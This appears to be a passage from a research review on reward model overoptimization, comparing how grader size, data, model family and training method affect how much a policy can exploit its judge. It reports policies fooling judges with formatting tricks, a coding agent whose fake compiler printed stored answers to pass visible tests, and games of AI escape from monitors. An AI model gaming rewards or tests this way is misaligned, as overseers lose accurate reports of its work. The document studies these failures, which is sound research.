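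### Judges of the same size from different families

Within each family, the larger judge was harder to fool. With the small policy, the plateau was 0.16 lower for an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge than for the 3-billion one, and 0.14 lower for a 7-billion OLMo judge than for the 1-billion one. The OLMo difference is only borderline significant. In both families the two sizes came from different releases, so size may not be the only cause.

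Across model families, a judge's size is a poor predictor of the plateau. Against the same small policy, the plateau was 0.37 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, 0.67 for the 8-billion Llama judge and 0.85 for the 7-billion OLMo judge. The 0.48 difference between the 7-billion Qwen and OLMo judges is larger than the 0.44 difference between the 3- and 7-billion Qwen judges. Replacing the 3-billion Qwen judge, whose plateau was 0.82, with the 7-billion OLMo judge would have more than doubled the judge's size and gained nothing.

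The three large judges solve GSM8K problems about equally well. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on the OLMo models, gives scores of 83.8% for the Qwen model, 83.4% for the Llama model and 85.1% for the OLMo model under one test setup. On MATH, which is harder, the scores are 69.9%, 42.5% and 32.5%, the same order as the judges' resistance to being fooled. The OLMo developers created training data specifically to raise GSM8K scores, which may be why their model does well on GSM8K and poorly on MATH. General mathematical skill could therefore explain the differences between the judges, but even an unrelated measure would have a one-in-six chance of putting three judges in the right order.

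The same problem limited Wang's attempt to predict which judges would be easy to fool. Wang compared eight measures taken before training and selected the one that best matched the first eight pairs. This was the calibration slope, which is how steeply the chance that an answer is correct rises with the judge's raw score. Wang then fixed the prediction formula and tested it on three new judges, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the two OLMo models, without looking at the results until the runs were complete.

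The calibration slope put two of the three pairs of judges in the right order, and AUC put all three in the right order. The slope's average error in predicting the plateau was 0.19, compared with 0.10 for AUC. Wang calls the test inconclusive because of the small number of judges. The test also used only the small policy, for which AUC and the capability gap give the same ranking, so even a clear success for AUC would not have favored the judge account.

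AUC is also unreliable for comparing judges from different families. On the large policy's answers, the 3-billion Llama judge and the 0.6-billion Qwen3 judge had almost the same AUC, 0.697 and 0.702 respectively. But the policy reached an h of 0.3 at step 34 with the Llama judge and at step 18 with the Qwen3 judge, and the plateaus were 0.80 and 0.98 respectively.

Chenyu Zhou's results also show that a judge's size gives limited protection. After the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy had trained on its own verdicts, the same model, acting as judge, accepted 91% of the policy's wrong answers. Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters accepted 83% and 77%. But a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model accepted 92%, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model accepted only 57%. The Llama model may have done better partly because its weaknesses differ from those of the Qwen judge that the policy had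 learned to fool. None of the other models served as the reward, so a policy trained against the Llama model might have found that model's weaknesses too.

How a judge reaches its verdict can matter more than its size. When Chenyu Zhou required a judge to commit to its own answer before using the policy's, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 72% to about 1%. A more accurate judge is also not always safer. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained the same starting policies against two 1.5-billion-parameter judges, and the policies exploited the more accurate judge more often.

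## What size stands in for: data, accuracy and model family

Wang's comparison of model families showed that parameter count can't fully explain why some graders are harder to exploit. Parameter count may stand in for how often a grader is wrong about the answers that a particular policy writes. If so, reducing those errors in other ways should help as much as using a larger grader, and policy size should matter only when it changes which answers the grader scores.

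### Data in place of parameters

In the 2022 OpenAI experiment, Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With a reward model of 12 million parameters, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning. The coefficients α and β changed less regularly with data than with size.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. With more data, they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not reach the threshold with much less data, although the team notes that some other internal findings contradict this.

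A threshold like this could also come from too few training steps, so the team tested whether repeating the same data would help. A reward model that always gives both answers a 50% chance has a loss of log 2, or 0.693. One pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.686, and four passes through them lowered it only to 0.684. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons, which involves the same amount of training as the four passes, lowered it to 0.655. The repeated passes left the gold reward unchanged, while the new comparisons raised it substantially.

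Gao and colleagues hypothesized that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of training data. Size would then matter only as one way of lowering the loss, and a small reward model with enough data could replace a large one. They report "some weak evidence" for this, from plotting each reward model's loss against the gold reward after best-of-1,000 sampling. But best-of-1,000 sampling applies only about 5.9 nats of optimization, and the held-out comparisons came from the policy before it was optimized. Two reward models could have equal loss on those comparisons and still differ on the more unusual answers that reinforcement learning produces.

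Later results suggest that this happens. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters performed similarly on preference tests, but the larger one was much better for reinforcement learning. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* compares reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters and reports that a higher score on RewardBench, a widely used accuracy test, did not necessarily lead to a better policy, and that a reward model's vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. Neither result strictly refutes the hypothesis, because accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, while the loss also depends on the size of the difference. But a larger reward model can evidently have advantages that a standard test doesn't measure.

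### How much optimization a dataset can support

Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on how much a policy can gain from M comparisons within a KL budget of K nats. In their model, every possible answer has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. The gain is the average gold reward of the chosen answers minus μ, and it satisfies

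gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The limit from K follows from a standard inequality that relates averages under two distributions to the KL divergence between them. The starting policy chooses answers without any information about their rewards, so its rewards have mean μ and no unusually heavy tails. The inequality then gives, for any positive t,

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Mroueh's limit has the same form.

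The limit from M follows from counting the answers compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, whose expected reward stays at μ. On average, at most 2pM of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. Even someone who knew their exact rewards could do no better than choose the best one. The best of N normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean, and a slightly more careful version of this argument gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

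If the comparisons cover every pair among about √(2M) answers, they give a full ranking of those answers. A policy that follows this ranking comes within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large.

The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit, so a developer who lets K grow beyond log(pM) gains little and risks overoptimization. If p is 0.01, log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4 nats with 30,000 comparisons and 8.7 nats with 300,000. The larger dataset supports best-of-n with n at about 16,000 instead of 1,600, but it raises the maximum gain only from 3.6σ to 4.2σ, or 17%. The 270,000 extra human comparisons would cost $351,000 at $1.30 each.

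Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted dependence on M with their three sizes of proxy, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts. For each trained proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3%, and M 57.1%.

With the two larger proxies, √(log M) again fit best, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation. When the team added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better than √(log M) for the smallest proxy. The experiment is strong evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the square root. It also doesn't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effects of more prompts and more training, because the smallest dataset covered two prompts and allowed a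 single update of the proxy's weights, while the largest allowed 500.

Neither the reward model's size nor the policy's appears in the limit, but size may still have an effect. The limit holds for any way of using the comparisons, and a larger reward model might come closer to it. Each proxy size also had its own fitted intercept and slope, so a larger proxy could do better at every M and still follow the same law.

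The theory also leaves out what a reward model learned before training on comparisons. A pretrained network can often tell a good answer from a bad one even if neither appeared in a training comparison, and larger networks are usually better at this. The closest equivalent in the formula is p, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a notion of how well preference data generalizes across prompts. If a larger reward model effectively doubled p, that would help as much as doubling the dataset.

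The policy could matter through σ, the spread of quality among its answers. If a larger policy's answers are more uniformly good, it gains less from the same comparisons, even if it exploits the reward model no more than a smaller policy does. Aouad and colleagues did not test this, because they used a single policy and did not train it.

### Errors on the policy's own answers

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* explains how one reward model can suit one policy and not another. The explanation depends on the reward variance, which measures how far apart the reward model's scores are for answers that the policy is likely to write:

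reward variance = the average of [r(x, y) − r̄]² over answers y drawn from π, where r̄ is their average score

Suppose a reward model gives every correct answer 0.9 and every wrong one 0.1. The variance of the reward is 0.16 for a policy that is right half the time, but about 0.013 for one that is right 98% of the time, because nearly all its answers get the same score. The reward model is perfectly accurate for both policies, but the second gets much less information from it. The paper proves a lower bound on the training time needed for a given gain, and this bound is inversely proportional to the cube root of the variance. In this example, the bound is about 2.3 times as high for the stronger policy.

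A further theorem shows that different starting policies can need different reward models. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, A and B. One reward model gives A a high score and everything else the same low score, and another does the same for B. A policy that sometimes produces A but almost never B learns quickly from the first reward model and can take arbitrarily long with the second. The second is better for a policy that sometimes produces B but almost never A. In the proof, both policies start with the same average gold reward, so neither is more capable.

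In the paper's experiments with four public reward models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, the reward model that produced the largest gain in gold reward changed with the starting policy. No ratio of sizes can represent this. In the earlier equation for overoptimization, two reward models of sizes r₁ and r₂ differ by a(log r₁ − log r₂) whatever the policy, under both the absolute-size and ratio readings. The threshold version allows the difference to vary, but the larger reward model always stays ahead.

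Another experiment in the same paper held both sizes constant. The policy had 2.8 billion parameters, and five reward models started from the same network as the policy. They differed in how many training prompts came with the policy's own answers and how many with answers from a standard dataset. The table shows three of the five.

| Prompts with the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers | Reward variance |
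|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |

The reward model in the last row would score highest on an ordinary benchmark. But reward models that were accurate on the dataset's answers and inaccurate on the policy's own answers trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimization. Since the size ratio was always 1, this is good evidence that the source of a reward model's training data can matter when neither size changes.

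The theorems cover how fast the gold reward rises but not when it starts to fall. A reward model with low variance barely moves the policy, so it could look robust after a fixed number of steps only because little optimization has taken place.

Even accuracy measured on the right set of answers would not fully replace size as a predictor. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove for a simplified policy that an error on an answer the policy almost never writes has a negligible effect. Some errors even help. If a policy often writes a mediocre answer and rarely an excellent one, training can stall on the mediocre answer, and scoring that answer too low prevents this. Shang and colleagues therefore designed a version of accuracy that ignores errors unlikely to do harm, given the policy's average score, and tested it with 13 reward models and four policies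 of 1 to 3 billion parameters. It usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Graders from the policy's own line of models

A reward model's origin can matter more than its benchmark score. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, against 17 reward models. Reward models that matched the policy in origin and training prompts raised its average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to around 60, although their benchmark scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5. Reward models built on Llama Instruct often had top benchmark scores but did not improve the policy. The policy also did worse, though by a smaller margin, when the reward model was trained on different prompts from the policy's.

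The relationship that mattered is closer than belonging to the same model family. Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct started from the same 8-billion-parameter base model and differ only in their later training, so parameter count can't distinguish reward models built on them.

Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each setup, so their results show how much a policy can learn from a reward model, not how soon it starts to exploit one. Using a reward model closely related to the policy may also have drawbacks, since Lu and colleagues found that verifiers are more lenient when they resemble the model they check. Such a reward model may be better at ranking the policy's typical answers but worse at noticing the mistakes the two models share.

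### The training method

The results were different when the same 8-billion-parameter policy was used with best-of-16 sampling. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) found a similar contrast with three types of reward model, all with 3 billion parameters. They performed alike under best-of-n, but the policies trained against two of them with PPO quickly got worse. Testing them only with best-of-n would have made all three look equally robust, and the evidence for the equal-loss hypothesis has this weakness.

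Changes to reinforcement learning itself can make up for a weaker grader. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that a sharp peak in the reward is probably an error. If a small change to an answer makes its score jump, the answer's quality has probably not jumped with it. They therefore subtract a penalty from the training objective:

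objective = J − γ‖∇J‖²

J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The algorithm estimates the penalty's effect by moving the weights slightly along the gradient, computing the gradient again and comparing the two gradients. Training then favors regions where the reward changes slowly.

In one test, a 0.5-billion-parameter policy learned to solve GSM8K problems from the scores of a language-model judge. With the penalty and a 1.5-billion-parameter judge, it did as well as a policy trained without the penalty against a stronger, 4-billion-parameter judge. Training took 84 minutes in the first setup and 88 minutes in the second.

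These judges received the correct answer along with the policy's solution, unlike the judges in Wang's GSM8K experiment. The policy fooled them with excess brackets and invented formatting tags rather than plausible mistakes. The penalty may be less useful against errors without a sharp peak, such as a reward that rises steadily with answer length. Ackermann and colleagues warn that the penalty could even draw a policy towards regions where the reward is flat but wrong.

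They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the same small judge, and trained both policies with rewards based on the correct answers. These runs show how much the apparent effect of policy size can depend on the training method. The table gives percent accuracy on test problems after training.

| Training method | 0.5-billion policy, judge | 0.5-billion policy, correct answers | 1.5-billion policy, judge | 1.5-billion policy, correct answers |
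|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 3.0 | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 20.7 | 52.1 | 1.9 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 44.2 | 55.5 | 72.4 |
| Gradient penalty | 41.0 | 56.2 | 67.8 | 75.7 |

Without a penalty, the larger policy collapsed while the smaller one improved, much as the ratio reading predicts. With a KL penalty, both policies improved about half as much with the judge as with the correct answers, which suggests that policy size has no effect. With the gradient penalty, the larger policy achieved 79% of its improvement with the correct answers, and the smaller one 71%. The larger policy had only one run per method, so its collapse could be partly bad luck, but each method alone could suggest a different conclusion about policy size.

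The way a policy is trained can also change how accurate the reward model is. When Ackermann and colleagues used a strong gradient penalty to train a policy to summarize Reddit posts, the reward model's loss on the policy's answers fell below its starting value. The policy had moved to answers that the unchanged reward model could rank more accurately.

### What a size experiment has to hold fixed

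Enlarging a reward model while keeping its training data the same measures the total effect of size, including any improvement in accuracy. A developer choosing between two reward models needs to know this total effect. Finding out whether size matters apart from accuracy requires reward models of different sizes that are equally accurate on the policy's own answers. The smaller model could reach that accuracy by training on more comparisons. The 2022 OpenAI experiment covered every combination of reward model size and dataset size, but only under best-of-n.

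In a comparison of policy sizes, the main risk is that the reward model is more accurate on one policy's answers than on the other's. Training the reward model on equal numbers of answers from both policies would reduce that risk, as would using policies and reward models from the same model family. Equal data doesn't guarantee equal accuracy, so the experimenter should also measure the reward model's errors on each policy's answers, before policy training and at several points during it.

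The training method and its penalties should be the same for every pair, and the experimenter should repeat the comparison with at least one other method. Identical settings may still affect two policies differently, because a learning rate that is safe for a small policy may destabilize a larger one. Wang's experiment met several of these conditions but used a single training method without a KL penalty. In the runs by Ackermann and colleagues, adding that penalty removed the larger policy's apparent disadvantage.

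## What each reading predicts when policies outgrow their graders

A developer who replaces a policy with one ten times larger can keep the old grader, make it ten times larger too, or enlarge it by less, such as threefold. The absolute-size, ratio and threshold readings give different predictions of how much optimization each pair can withstand.

### Three futures in numbers

We can quantify the disagreement with the reinforcement learning law from Gao and colleagues, R = d(α − β log d), where R is the gold reward and d is the square root of the KL distance. The gold reward peaks at d* = exp(α/β − 1), so the safe KL budget is d*² nats.

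The paper plots its coefficients but does not tabulate them, so the values here are illustrative. The starting grader and policy are the same size, with α = 1 and β = 0.35. As in the earlier example with invented coefficients, a grader ten times larger lowers β by 0.05. Under the absolute-size reading, nothing else changes β. Under the ratio reading, a policy ten times larger raises β by 0.05. Under the threshold version, β rises by 0.05 for each factor of ten by which the policy exceeds its grader, and policy size otherwise has no effect.

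Each cell of the table gives the peak position d*, with the safe KL budget in brackets.

| Change from the starting pair | Absolute-size reading | Ratio reading | Threshold version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 (41 nats) | 6.4 (41 nats) | 6.4 (41 nats) |
| Policy ×10, grader unchanged | 6.4 (41 nats) | 4.5 (20 nats) | 4.5 (20 nats) |
| Policy ×10, grader ×10 | 10.3 (106 nats) | 6.4 (41 nats) | 10.3 (106 nats) |
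| Policy ×10, grader ×3 | 7.9 (62 nats) | 5.3 (28 nats) | 6.3 (40 nats) |

If the grader never changes, the budget would halve under the ratio reading, then fall to about 12 and then 7 nats with two further tenfold increases in policy size. Under the absolute-size reading, it would stay at 41 nats throughout.

In the threshold version, a grader that the policy has outgrown has to grow only with the square root of policy size. A grader about 3.2 times larger therefore makes up for a tenfold larger policy. Enlarging the grader helps in two ways, because it lowers β directly and also reduces the ratio of policy size to grader size. A developer who starts with a grader ten times the policy's size could enlarge the policy tenfold before the threshold mattered.

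The table simplifies by holding α constant. In the 2022 comparison, the larger policy gained less gold reward but peaked at almost the same KL distance. Since the peak's position depends only on α/β, the law can describe this result only if both coefficients shrank in about the same proportion. A test of the forecasts should therefore estimate both α and β for each policy. It should also measure KL distance. The largest policy peaked earlier under the reasoning judge of Raychev and colleagues, but that peak was recorded in training steps, so it doesn't settle which column is right.

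### Reusing a grader or enlarging it

Under the absolute-size reading, a developer can reuse a good grader for larger policies, but under the ratio reading, the grader must grow as fast as the policy to keep the KL budget from shrinking. Growing the grader takes a lot of compute because it has to score every answer the policy writes during training.

The readings also imply different small trials for planning a large run. Suppose a developer wants to train the pair in which both models are ten times larger. If only the grader's size matters, a trial with the small policy and the full-size grader would give the right KL budget. If the ratio matters, the developer would need to run the trial with a grader as small as its policy. The absolute-size reading gives a safe budget of 106 nats, and the ratio reading gives 41. A developer who wrongly assumes the absolute-size reading would therefore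 plan to exceed the safe budget by 65 nats, while one who wrongly assumes the ratio reading would leave 65 nats unused.

These two mistakes are not equally costly. At the peak, α − β log d* equals β, so a run that goes m times as far as the peak ends with a gold reward of

R(m · d*) = m(1 − log m) · R*

where R* is the height of the peak. Training to 106 nats instead of 41 makes m about 1.6 and loses 16% of the peak gain. Stopping at 41 nats instead of 106 makes m about 0.62 and loses 8%. A developer who doesn't know which reading is right therefore has some reason to plan as if the ratio matters. The real cost of going too far could be higher, since a policy may collapse instead of declining smoothly, as the larger policy did in Ackermann and colleagues' runs without a penalty.

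Another option is to look for the peak separately in each run. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* proposes a way to do this without a stronger grader. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten answers per prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The method then compares the probability the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. If training has taught the policy what the rubric requires, the two probabilities are close.

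With the weak verifier, the probabilities came closest at the step where the reference panel's score peaked for the policies of 7 and 14 billion parameters, and 75 steps before the peak for the policy of 32 billion. Stopping there would have lost at most 0.13% of the panel's peak score at any size, while stopping where the weak verifier's own reward was highest would have lost 0.45% to 1.81%. The difference is small because these policies declined only slightly. The method also needs a written rubric, which an ordinary reward model doesn't have, but a developer who uses the method doesn't have to assume that a budget measured on a small policy applies to a large one.

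### Retraining the grader

The forecasts so far are for a reward model that stays fixed while the policy trains. Developers can instead pause training, collect comparisons of the current policy's answers and train a new reward model. This should help because the original reward model learned from answers that the policy no longer writes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that, because of this mismatch, standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. The paper's method makes the reward model more accurate on the current policy's answers without new comparisons, and reached a higher final reward than standard PPO.

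Gao and colleagues used their law to estimate the benefit of retraining. Suppose a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. One round gains (d/k)[α − β log(d/k)], and k of them together gain

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold reward. For the starting pair in the table, splitting the 41 nats into two rounds would raise the gain from 2.2 to 3.8.

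The formula also moves the peak to k times the old d*, so the safe KL budget grows by a factor of k². Under the ratio reading, two rounds would raise the tenfold larger policy's budget from 20 nats to 80, about twice what the original policy could use with a single reward model. Retraining once would then more than compensate for the policy's growth, and the choice between the readings would matter much less.

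This prediction is probably too optimistic. The formula assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances d add up. Gao and colleagues base the second assumption on their finding that d grows steadily during training. The predicted gain also grows without limit as k increases. Shorter rounds keep the policy on the steep first part of the curve, where the law is unreliable. Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, but they didn't test it.

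Holding β constant also leaves out a worry of those who support the capability-gap view, that a more skilled policy is harder to grade. If they are right, β should rise from round to round as training improves the policy, even with both models' parameter counts fixed, although new comparisons would push β down.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested retraining over four rounds, with eight runs for nearly every setup. The policy had 410 million parameters, about 5.9 times as many as the smaller reward model (70 million) and 2.6 times as many as the larger one (160 million). In each round, the policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, the gold model picked the better answer in each pair, and a new reward model trained on these choices.

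With the first reward model, gold scores turned negative beyond a KL distance of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, they stayed positive even at large KL distances, provided that each round restarted from the original policy. The improvement slowed after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four. In every round, the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again once the policy had moved far enough, which was not visible from the averages alone.

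Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because it gave the reward model more data. But retraining also helped when the amount of data stayed constant, so comparisons of newer answers did more than add data. Even with retraining, the reward model with 160 million parameters consistently beat the one with 70 million.

The study also gives a reason to doubt that distances can be added across rounds. The 2022 formula describes a policy that continues from where the last round ended. In the study, policies that continued this way did worst because they couldn't recover once they had overoptimized, and restarting from the original policy was most reliable. The study didn't test the formula directly, though, because each round lasted 6,000 steps, long enough for serious overoptimization, and a developer following the formula would stop each round early.

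Retraining the reward model depends on a source of better labels. The gold model was much larger than the policy and could judge its answers in every round. If a policy had surpassed every available labeler, developers would be retraining the reward model on the labelers' mistakes.

The retraining formula and the law behind it could also fail if a policy became capable of deliberate manipulation. Gao and colleagues think this capability might come with a sudden change in behavior, which smooth curves fitted to weaker models would not predict.

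### Stronger coding agents and fixed tests

With software tests, the grader can stay the same while the models get stronger. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination, and the difference between the two pass rates shows how much the visible score overstates the program's quality.

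Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models that scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but even the strongest models had one. The smaller gap among stronger models appears to contradict the ratio reading, which predicts that a stronger policy will do more damage if the grader stays the same.

However, the evidence is only correlational. The models came from different developers and ran in different agent software, so they differed in much more than strength. The gap also depends heavily on programming ability. When a program passes almost all the visible tests, its gap is roughly the share of hidden tests it fails. A model that is better at programming writes code that fails fewer hidden tests, whether or not it exploits the visible tests.

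Tests also have different weaknesses from learned graders. A test gives a definite result based only on the behavior it checks, so faulty code can't pass just by looking plausible. A reward model or judge can misjudge the answer it is scoring, and the main worry about stronger policies is that their mistakes are more convincing. The agents also revised their programs in response to test results without any change to their weights, so *SpecBench* can't show what a model would learn from training against the tests.

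Deliberate cheating was rare, but on one task an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognized the visible test programs and printed stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the fake one because its visible score was higher. More often, features worked on their own but failed when combined. One database program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones.

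Zhao and colleagues also made the grader more demanding by adding visible tests that combined several features. The gap fell from 35 to 9 percentage points on the database task, rose by 25 points on the compiler task, and barely changed on several others. The extra tests seemed to help when the agent could already build what they checked but the original tests hadn't required it.

### Forecasts based on capability

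Parameter counts may be the wrong basis for a forecast if skill is what matters. Engels and colleagues modeled oversight as a contest in which skill can help one side more than the other. They estimated how much skill helps each side in four games, prompting language models to play the overseer or its opponent.

In debates and in simulated attempts by an AI to escape its monitor, more skilled overseers did better, while the opponent's skill made little difference. This resembles the absolute-size reading. In Mafia, a game about finding a hidden enemy, skill helped both sides but helped the overseers more. In a game where one model hid a flaw in a program and another looked for it, skill helped the attacker more, but mainly because more of the stronger attackers' altered programs worked. Their working flaws were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker attackers.

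The same gap in general skill can therefore be more dangerous on one task than on another. For an opponent 400 rating points above the overseer, the model predicts that oversight succeeds 9.4% of the time in the escape game and 51.7% in debate, where a judge who guessed would be right half the time. These games involve no training against the overseer, so the results may underestimate what a policy could learn to exploit.

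The predictions already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose skill helps both sides equally and the overseer has a 400-point advantage over an equally skilled opponent. The overseer then succeeds half the time against a system with 400 points more general skill. Adding an intermediate model 200 points above the overseer raises the success rate to 58%, since both checks must succeed and each does so 76% of the time. Without the initial advantage, a single check succeeds 9% of the time and the two-step chain 6%. Upgrading the grader in stages therefore helps only if judging is sufficiently easier than deceiving the judge.
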